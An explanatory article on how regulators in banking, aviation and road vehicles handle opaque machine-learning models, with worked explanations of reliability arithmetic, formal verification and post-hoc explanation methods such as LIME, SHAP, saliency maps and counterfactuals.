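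So the safeguards mostly protect against sudden or erratic failures. They are weaker against a model that is consistently wrong about one kind of borrower, a fault that an explanation might reveal. The proposal leaves such errors to human oversight and data management, but it is uncertain how well people can oversee a model they don't understand.

#### Stricter limits for capital models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat capital models separately. Banning opaque ones would give banks less reason to develop models that might measure risk better. Their compromise is to allow opaque models only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or to set a higher output floor than Basel III does. They don't suggest a figure for the higher floor. With the 85% floor in the example above, the bank would save $96 million of capital by using its model, compared with $176 million under the present floor.

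The capital floor is probably the most robust of the conditions, because it depends on arithmetic and not on anyone's judgment of the model. But if the model correctly rates loans as safe, the floor makes the bank hold capital it doesn't need, and the bank may prefer riskier loans that the floor doesn't affect.

### Other supervisors' conditions

Few national supervisors have detailed rules for managing models, and those that do differ in how much understanding they expect. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, expects a lot. The 2023 draft of its guideline E-23 expected validators to ensure that the people concerned with a model could understand it. The final guideline, published in September 2025 and effective from 1 May 2027, counts AI methods in general as models, while the US guidance leaves out the kinds that are hardest to explain.

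The PRA's 2023 principles describe explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The PRA expects a bank to understand a model's merits and limitations and to tell the model's users about them. A bank can do much of this with an opaque model, because test results can show that the model does badly on, say, self-employed borrowers even if nobody knows why.

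The European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The performance requirement resembles the first half of the waiver, which requires the developer to show that the extra complexity is worth it. But the ECB expects both explainability and performance, while under the waiver better performance could excuse a shortfall in explanation.

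Singapore's central bank has focused on what banks can realistically do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite its 2024 finding that no well-established methods exist for explaining what generative AI produces or assessing whether it is fair. Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify its decisions to others, such as clients, investors or auditors. It wanted to know what drove the results or how the system behaved under different conditions.

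Insurance supervisors have a longer list of options. Their international association, the IAIS, published a paper on AI in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine its traditional models. It could use a complex system provided it also uses tools such as SHAP or LIME. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations, it could consider a simpler model instead. If it can't explain a highly complex system as well as it would like, it should consider and document other measures, such as guardrails and human oversight. A system that can't be relied on in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

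The suggestion that insurers use simpler models when risks are high is in tension with the waiver, which exists mainly for important uses where the complex model is better. Suppose an insurer's opaque model predicts flood losses much more accurately than its traditional one. If the insurer chooses the traditional model because it is worried about mistakes, it will make more of them. The IAIS allows either choice, so the insurer and its supervisor still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

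### Who decides that a model is better

The waiver depends on evidence that the opaque model performs clearly better, which the bank will usually produce itself. As with Rudin's stricter rule, the bank may not look hard for a good simple model to compare it with, and the result may depend on the performance measure the bank chooses. The bank also chooses which years of data to use in the comparison.

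A supervisor could reduce the problem by naming several interpretable methods that the bank must try and setting the measures in advance. For capital models, at least one measure should check the level of predicted losses as well as the ranking of borrowers.

Some portfolios are too small or too safe to show clearly which model predicts defaults better. A bank with 2,000 loans to large companies, of which 0.2% default in a typical year, will see about four defaults. If one model predicts four and another predicts six, the bank learns almost nothing about which is better from a single year with five defaults. It might need a decade of data, including a recession, and by then it would have replaced both models.

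The other condition for the waiver, that the explainability gap is limited, is just as hard to check. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also say that supervisors' staff will need training to understand what banks submit, and that this will be difficult even for interpretable models. A supervisor without that expertise would rely on the bank's own opinion of its model.

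### Models from outside suppliers

Many banks don't build the models they use, especially language models, which generally cost more to develop than a financial firm can afford. A bank is still responsible for a model it buys. Under SR 26-2, it should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have someone validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

Supervisors disagree about what to do when a model's supplier won't provide enough information. SR 11-7 accepted that a bank might have to rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the outputs change). Japan's supervisor accepts validation based on the best information available. The UAE's central bank requires banks to understand the model fully.

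The UAE's rule gives suppliers a reason to disclose more if enough of their customers are subject to it. The Japanese approach demands less of banks but rewards secrecy, because a supplier that discloses less faces a less thorough validation. For generative AI in the EU, a code of practice for developers partly addresses this problem with a standard form listing the information they should share.

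A supplier can also change a model after the bank has tested its stability from outside. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the existing guidelines don't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model. A waiver would therefore need a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates and let the bank keep the old version until it has repeated the tests.

Conditions on individual banks also don't address the risk that arises when many banks use the same product. If 40 banks license a credit model that underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, each may stay within its own limits, but all 40 will take losses at the same time. Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider how shared data and methods could affect several of its models together. Supervisors would have to do the same across the banking system, because only they have the information.

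### Whether guidance without penalties is enough

Conditional acceptance works only if banks keep meeting the conditions. A bank might be allowed to use an opaque model because it promised monthly stability tests, then stop running the tests and keep using the model without that safeguard. US agencies would not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. They could intervene once poor practice became unsafe or unsound, but with an opaque model that may be hard to recognise before losses occur.

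Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2025 that he feared the US would lower its guardrails too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but objects to exempting them without a replacement. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

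Supervisors reply that the old arrangement had become a burden. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, says supervisors gradually applied the 2011 guidance in ways nobody had intended, and that new technologies may need a different approach. She expects banks' other risk-management practices to cover generative and agentic AI. She also says the guidance on outside suppliers has been too vague, and that the Federal Reserve is working to simplify it so that it doesn't stop banks from adopting new tools. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that forbidding better models could leave banks worse at managing their risks.

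This argument has some merit. If examiners treat guidance as a checklist, a bank may produce 200 pages of documentation for a model that needed a good test. Banks also still face scrutiny. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a new set of questions and risk tiers for their examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Stanley argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that banks must still deal with the risks even where the agencies have written no guidance.

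But an examiner's question isn't a condition of approval. The reply is a good argument for flexible guidance on ordinary models, but a weaker one when a bank asks to be excused from explaining its model. A supervisor could keep SR 26-2 as advice and still make the stability tests and limits on use conditions of a particular waiver, which the bank would lose if it broke them. Supervisors already have this kind of power over capital models, which need their approval, so it would be easiest to start there. Banks approve ordinary lending models themselves, so US supervisors would first have to create an approval or waiver that they could withdraw.

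## Evidence from the design process in aircraft and vehicle safety

A bank supervisor can let a bank try an opaque model and withdraw permission if the loans go bad, but an aviation authority can't wait for bad results, because the failures it worries about could kill everyone on board. Long before AI, aviation authorities already couldn't rely on tests alone, because the failures they have to rule out are too rare to show up in any affordable test.

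### Why testing can't show that failures are rare enough

The usual requirement for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They think the requirement is reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

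If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which drops to 5% when λn is about 3. So engineers who see no failures in n hours can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 hours without a failure, they can say only that the system probably fails less than once every 333 hours. To show that the rate is below one per billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 340 years of nonstop flying. If they changed the software during testing, they would have to start again or show that the change had introduced no new fault.

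Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer by asking what someone with no other evidence should believe. After t hours without a failure, the odds are even that the system will run for another t hours.

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible shortcuts. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

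The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, then in a system that runs once a second, two versions will fail together and outvote the third only about once in 90 million hours. But when researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take another test too long to run.

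Testing can still be useful for a model that is allowed to be wrong fairly often. PathAI could learn a lot about its liver-grading tool from 1,501 cases because pathologists disagree on a large share of them.

### How conventional software fills the gap

Aviation authorities make up for the missing test evidence by checking how engineers built the software. Suppose the software must sound a warning if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which lines implement which requirement. Reviewers can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that still lack code, and code that shouldn't be there because no requirement calls for it. Testers then check each requirement and measure which parts of the code their tests ran. Any part that never ran needs a test or an explanation.

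This work is strictest for software whose failure would do the most harm. Authorities grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this fills the gap. They quote the aviation software standard of the time, which set no numerical limit on software errors because nobody had a trustworthy way of estimating them. In their view, regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then certifying software on evidence that couldn't establish it. A development method's good record doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n+1)/(n+2), or about 92% after ten projects.

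Airliner software has had a very good record in service, which is some evidence that the method works better than anyone could prove in advance. But tracing only shows that the code meets its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software worked largely as its designers had specified, and their specification allowed it to push the nose down on the basis of a single sensor.

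### How a trained network breaks the chain

Nobody writes the code that a neural network uses to decide what counts as a runway. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that the network's intended behaviour comes partly from the training data instead of written requirements, which undermines the usual checks. Engineers can't link a requirement to particular weights, because the weights mean nothing to a human reader. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage, which makes it pointless to measure which parts of the network the tests have run.

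The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute "learning assurance". Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, perform well on new data, and tolerate disturbances.

An invented camera system that helps pilots find the runway shows how this would work:

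1. The engineers write down what the system must do, how serious a failure would be, and the conditions it is meant for, such as daylight, at least 5 km of visibility and paved runways. EASA calls this description the operational design domain.
2. They collect and label pictures that cover those conditions, check the labels, and look for gaps, such as too few wet runways. They keep some pictures for the final test, preferably from airports that appear nowhere in the training data.
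3. They train the network and record the data, settings and software they used, so that anyone can trace the finished version back to its ingredients. Then they lock it.
4. They test the locked network on the pictures they kept back, estimate how well it will do on new ones, and check that blur or sensor noise doesn't upset it.
5. They move the network to the aircraft's computer, which may have less memory and round numbers differently, and show that its behaviour hasn't got worse.
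6. They test the whole system against the original requirements, and record data in service so that they can spot problems later.

Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, so EASA describes the process as W-shaped.

The new chain leads back to data instead of code, and it is weaker. An auditor can find out which 200,000 pictures the network was trained on, but not whether it recognises runways by their markings or by the grass beside them. The checks on the data also depend on someone having listed the right conditions. The 3/n rule still applies, so if the network made no mistakes on 30,000 independent pictures, the engineers could claim an error rate below one in 10,000 pictures. Successive frames from one landing aren't independent, so the rate they could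 claim from those would be higher.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its network. This is a practical problem for step 1, and it matters because every later step depends on that step.

EASA has responded to such uncertainties by limiting what networks may do. Under the 2024 paper, it will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and networks that learn without labels only at level D or below. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommended designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to depend on it so heavily. They cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good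 it seemed.

#### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

EASA says any safety-related AI system should be explainable, even with learning assurance. It distinguishes the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need.

A pilot on final approach might need to know only that glare is hiding the runway from the camera, but she needs to know immediately. An investigator has months and will want the recorded images, the network's outputs and as much detail as possible about how it works internally. EASA covers explanations for investigators under AI assurance, alongside learning assurance, and explanations for pilots under human factors. It also expects developers to record data in flight, because an investigator can't work out from wreckage what a network did.

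EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a network well enough to meet all the agency's objectives. They must then address the remaining risk in another way, for instance by having a simpler system monitor the network. So an incomplete explanation doesn't automatically rule a system out, much as under the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for banks.

### Where the aviation rules stand

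None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, setting out general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general rules to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving in that direction. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prevents continuous learning.

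The concept paper has moved faster, with EASA (2026) releasing a proposed third issue in June for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with a remote human or no human. According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft treats the operational design domain, the conditions a system was built for, as a "proxy" for tracing. Engineers who can't link an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred under those conditions. The essay also describes a proposal to lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes flying safer overall, except where a failure could be most catastrophic.

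The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap calls for using existing safety processes wherever they work, beginning with less critical uses, and approving only models that have stopped learning before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests favourable cruising altitudes to pilots, such as ones that save fuel. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The network was only level D, and the pilot could ignore its advice. One of the paper's authors works for Collins, so the paper's praise for the project isn't independent, but the agreement shows that a regulator can fit a neural network into existing rules when its failure would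 do little harm.

Industry and regulators have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025, the two bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. It was still a draft when EUROCAE later listed a target of the end of 2026. The first version will cover only levels C and D because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for more critical levels.

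The FAA worries that the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to state and demonstrate properties such as the model's expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The criticism is fair, because a team can document every step carefully and still train a bad network. But the finished model's test results depend on how the team chose the test data, so the FAA would still need some evidence about the process.

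### Proving what a network will do

A mathematical proof about a network can cover every input in a range, not just the ones someone thought to test. It doesn't require anyone to explain why the network behaves as it does.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had a table that gave the best advice for each situation, but at more than two gigabytes it was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers compressed it into 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

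In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built a tool called Reluplex to check these networks. Each network has 300 neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we specify which neurons pass numbers on and which give zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by considering a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to.

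Reluplex tries to prove a property by searching for a counterexample. One property is that the network never advises that no turn is needed when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Reluplex looked for any combination of the five inputs in that range that would produce this advice, and found none in any of the 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked for this property. Because the search was exhaustive, this result proves that the property holds for those networks. For another property, Reluplex found a counterexample, a situation in which a network gave advice its designers hadn't wanted. Random testing could easily have missed it.

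Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem of obtaining these guarantees is NP-complete, so the computing time can grow very quickly as networks get bigger. Some of their checks took more than a day even on networks this small. Later tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but usually for narrower claims, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture will change its label.

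A bigger obstacle is deciding what to prove. A condition such as "straight ahead and coming closer" is easy to define with distances and angles, but nobody can write down which combinations of a million pixels show a pedestrian. If someone could, there would be little need for the network. Proof therefore works best when each input already has a clear meaning, as a distance or an angle does. Rudin's interpretable models also work best with such inputs.

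Even a correct proof applies only to a mathematical description of the system. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software in 1993, and it also applies to ACAS Xu. The proof doesn't cover what happens if a sensor reports the wrong distance, and the onboard computer may round numbers in ways the proof doesn't account for. A guarantee about each piece of advice also doesn't ensure that a series of turns will avoid a collision.

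### Safety cases for road vehicles

Road vehicle regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night, then support the claim with track tests, simulations, an analysis of what happens if a camera fails, and records from road trials. Assessors look for weaknesses in the argument. Safety cases suit opaque models because the manufacturer can combine several kinds of evidence, and no single kind has to be sufficient on its own.

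But the company that wants approval writes the argument, and it may look only for supporting evidence. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case, yet one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had missed serious dangers. Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic shows why 30 years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

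The UN's vehicle rules, which the EU and many other countries apply, treat automated driving differently from driver assistance. Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that take over driving in a single lane. The manufacturer must show an assessor how it has analysed the hazards, and the authority runs its own tests. A draft global regulation that a UN working party agreed in January 2026 would extend this approach to automated driving in general. It would require a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, track and road tests, and monitoring after approval.

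Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must check that the driver is paying attention and warn her if she isn't. The manufacturer must submit a safety analysis and, once the system is on the road, report on its safety.

#### The Dutch decision on Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) falls under the driver-assistance rules despite its name. Tesla says that in 2024 it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with neural networks trained on video. This removed code that an auditor might have traced to requirements.

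In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before sale, whereas US manufacturers certify their own. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system for use in the Netherlands in April 2026. It based the approval partly on Regulation 171 and partly on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. To get an exemption, a manufacturer must provide test results showing that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is provisional and applies only in the country that grants it, unless other countries accept it or the European Commission authorises it for the whole EU.

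The RDW said it had studied and tested the system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. Tesla had reported driving more than a million kilometres on European roads in its own tests. By the 3/n rule, a million kilometres without a death would show only that the death rate was probably below 3 per million kilometres. Dutch roads have roughly 5 deaths per billion kilometres, so showing with 95% confidence that the system's rate is no higher would take about 600 million kilometres without a death.

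Unlike experimental aircraft, cars can cover such distances. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with the system, mostly in North America. This is much stronger evidence than the European tests on their own, but American roads and signs differ from European ones, and Tesla has updated the software many times. The figures also describe the system together with a driver who can step in, so they can't show how the networks would perform alone.

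The RDW's decision depends on that driver. She may take her hands off the wheel, but she must watch the road and be ready to take over at once, and she remains legally responsible. Cameras check whether she is paying attention. If she is, she can correct a mistake that nobody could have predicted from the networks' design. But she gets less practice at correcting the system as it improves, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost 28 metres in each second she takes to react.

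Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight the RDW gave to the driver and how much to the software, because it doesn't publish the details of applications, which it regards as commercially sensitive. Some secrecy about the design may be justified, but the RDW could publish the safety claims it accepted, the tests supporting each one and the number of times drivers had to intervene, without revealing how the networks work.

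## How post-hoc explanation methods work and what can be proved about them

The Dutch vehicle authority could approve Tesla's system without knowing how its neural networks reach their outputs, but a US lender whose model has 900 decision trees needs a post-hoc method to give its reasons for refusing credit. How reliable those reasons are depends on what the method calculates and on the choices made by whoever runs it.

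### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain a single output of any model. A model may be complicated overall and still roughly follow a straight line near one case, so LIME fits a simple model there:

ξ(x) = the g in G with the lowest L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case, f is the opaque model, and G is a family of simple models, usually weighted sums of inputs. The explanation ξ(x) is the best member g of that family. L measures how badly g matches f near x. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which can rule out any g that uses more than K inputs. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues use

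L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum covers many altered copies z of the case. Each copy has a simplified form z′, such as a list of which words of a message remain, and g takes z′ as its input. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight. The width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

The procedure has four steps:

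1. Make a few thousand altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words or greying out random patches of a picture.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Choose K inputs and fit a weighted sum to the recorded outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

The user picks the number of copies, K, the distance, the width and the simplified form. The width can change the explanation. Suppose an applicant owes $6,000 on her cards, and the risk predicted by the bank's model is flat for card debt between $5,000 and $7,000 but rises sharply above that. A copy with $7,500 of card debt gets a weight of about 0.0001 if σ is $500, and 0.78 if σ is $3,000. LIME reports that card debt made no difference if the width is narrow, and that it raised her risk if the width is wide. Both reports are right about their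 own neighbourhood, but the method doesn't determine which neighbourhood she should care about.

The simplified form also limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its brownish tint. No list of patches can explain that label, because every patch has the tint. They also warn that a straight line may fit the model badly even close to the case, but the user can measure the misfit on the altered copies and report it.

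People can also misread a LIME explanation that fits the model perfectly. Suppose a model estimates patients' health from the combined weight of a patient and their wheelchair, and the weight of the wheelchair alone. The wheelchair's weight has nothing to do with health, but the model has to subtract it to get the patient's weight. LIME will correctly give it a large coefficient, but a reader who takes this as a fact about patients, rather than about the model, may conclude that heavy wheelchairs are a sign of disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls such inputs suppressor variables and finds that several explanation methods can't mark them as unimportant.

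### SHAP

SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the inputs of one case one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change that follows when its value becomes known. The order matters, so the method averages over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

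Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, and M is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is its size. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. v(S) is the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in S. With 30 inputs there are more than 500 million sets for each input, so software usually has to approximate the sum or use shortcuts that work for a particular kind of model.

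Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has all three of the following properties. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. An input that is missing from the case gets no credit. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its credit doesn't fall.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SHAP's uniqueness proof takes as fixed the function v, which assigns a value to each set of known inputs. Someone has to choose v, so the proof doesn't establish that SHAP gives the one correct explanation. For example, a model with 30 inputs normally can't run on 12, so the user must decide how to fill in the other 18. The user can draw their values from random past cases or only from past cases that share the 12 known values.

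#### An unused input that gets credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show with a small example how much this matters. A model has two yes/no inputs, A and B, each yes half the time. The model uses only A, and outputs 1 if A is yes and 0 if A is no. In the data, however, B always equals A. When both are yes, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP has a difference of 0.5 to divide between A and B.

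| Inputs known | Expected output, filled in independently | Expected output, from matching cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, A adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second and B adds nothing, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. With matching cases, whichever input comes first adds 0.5, because knowing B is as good as knowing A, and the second adds nothing. Each input therefore averages 0.25 over the two orders, so B gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

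Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with matching cases and used independent filling as a shortcut. Janzing and colleagues think the shortcut is right and the definition is wrong. They argue that explaining an algorithm should mean asking what happens when someone changes its inputs, and here changing B does not affect the output.

Independent filling runs the model on cases that don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites earlier work showing that this method can give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated. In the example, a case with A yes and B no never occurs, so the developer could replace the model with one that uses only B without changing the output for any real case. But A's credit would drop to 0 and B's would rise to 0.5.

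So matching cases can't reveal which of the two inputs the model uses. Independent filling can, but only by relying on the model's behaviour in cases where nobody has tested it. Independent filling seems the better choice for a US credit notice, which must describe factors the lender actually considered. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's outputs carry information about race might prefer matching cases, even if she can't accuse the lender of using race as an input.

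*Causal Shapley Values* offers a third option, which separates an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. This adds another choice, because the user has to specify which inputs cause which.

#### A refusal that neither input can reverse

Now suppose a lender approves an applicant only if A and B are both yes. The inputs are independent and each is yes half the time, so a quarter of applicants get approved and the average output is 0.25. This applicant has a no for both, so her output is 0.

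Whichever input comes first lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0, because one no is enough for a refusal. The second changes nothing, so each input gets half of −0.25, or −0.125. Both ways of filling in missing inputs give the same answer here because the inputs are independent.

Fixing A alone would not get the applicant approved, and neither would fixing B alone, although she may reasonably read "A: −0.125" to mean that fixing A would help. If she changed A to a yes and applied again, the lender would still refuse her, but SHAP would now give A +0.125 and B −0.375. Both sets of values correctly divide the gap between her output and the average, but they aren't instructions for getting approved.

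### Saliency maps

For pictures, the simplest method measures how sensitive the model's score is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score near the picture by a weighted sum:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

S is the model's score for one label, such as "tumour", I is any picture written as a list of numbers, and I₀ is the picture the model judged. The list w is the gradient, which shows how quickly the score changes as each number in the picture changes, and b is a constant. A colour pixel has three numbers, so Simonyan and colleagues use the largest of the three after removing the signs:

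M(i, j) = the largest |w(i, j, k)| over the colours k

M(i, j) is the brightness of the map at row i and column j. The map omits signs, so a bright spot may mark something that counted against the label. The user chooses which label to explain and how to combine the colours.

The map shows sensitivity, which can differ from importance. If a tumour has already pushed the score to its maximum, small changes to the tumour's pixels won't affect the score, and the tumour will look dark on the map.

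Integrated Gradients, a later method, deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from an uninformative picture to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the real picture, x′ is the baseline, or starting picture, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. The user has to choose the baseline and often chooses a black picture. A pixel that is black in the real picture then gets no credit, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This is a serious drawback if the sign of disease is a dark patch.

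Maps based on single pixels also tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an alternative called Grad-CAM, which works on a layer inside the network. This layer has many channels, each a coarse grid showing where the network has detected some pattern.

1. Calculate the gradient of the label's score for every cell of every channel.
2. Average the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel.
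3. Add up the channels using those weights, and set any negative totals to zero.

The user chooses the layer, usually the last one of its kind. If that layer has 14 × 14 cells and the picture has 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Software then stretches and smooths the grid, which can make the map look more precise than it is.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. The basic calculation looks for the smallest change that does so:

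v* = the v with the smallest ‖v‖ such that c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

The applicant's data are x, the model's decision is c, v is a change to the data, and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. The user has to choose how to measure size. Suppose a refused applicant could have got the loan with $3,000 less debt or $9,000 more income. The debt change is smaller in dollars. But if debts typically vary by $2,000 between applicants and incomes by $30,000, the income change is smaller relative to the typical variation (0.3 times, compared with 1.5 times for debt). The lender may also exclude changes the applicant can't make, such as a change in age.

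A counterfactual explanation would have helped the applicant who answered no twice more than SHAP did, because it would have shown that both answers had to change. But the smallest change that would alter a decision is hard to find in an opaque model, so most software looks for a small change that may not be the smallest, and different searches may find different ones.

### Whether SHAP picks out the inputs that matter

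The computer scientists Huang and Marques-Silva argue that SHAP's theory is flawed, not just the way people interpret it. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that exact Shapley values can credit an irrelevant input, rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one, and give a relevant input no credit.

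SHAP can give a nonzero score to an input that is irrelevant to a decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a yes for either A or B, and an applicant has a yes for A and a no for B. Her yes for A guarantees approval, so B is irrelevant. But if the inputs are independent and each is yes half the time, SHAP gives A a score of +0.375 and B a score of −0.125.

A relevant input can receive zero credit, though this requires a slightly odder model. Suppose a lender uses three such inputs, approving if B and C are both yes and refusing if both are no. If B is yes and C is no, it approves only if A is yes. If B is no and C is yes, it approves only if A is no. An applicant has a yes for all three. A is relevant because A and B together guarantee her approval, while neither does so alone. But revealing A when only B is known raises her expected output by 0.25, and revealing it when only C is known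 lowers it by 0.25. In the other orders it changes nothing, so the changes cancel and A's credit is exactly 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that software that approximates Shapley values can't guarantee a correct ranking either, and that its use in high-risk fields will "inevitably" lead people to overlook important inputs. The examples prove that misleading cases exist but not that they are common, so they don't support a claim that strong. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) says that the earlier demonstration listed every possible small function, which isn't feasible beyond a few inputs.

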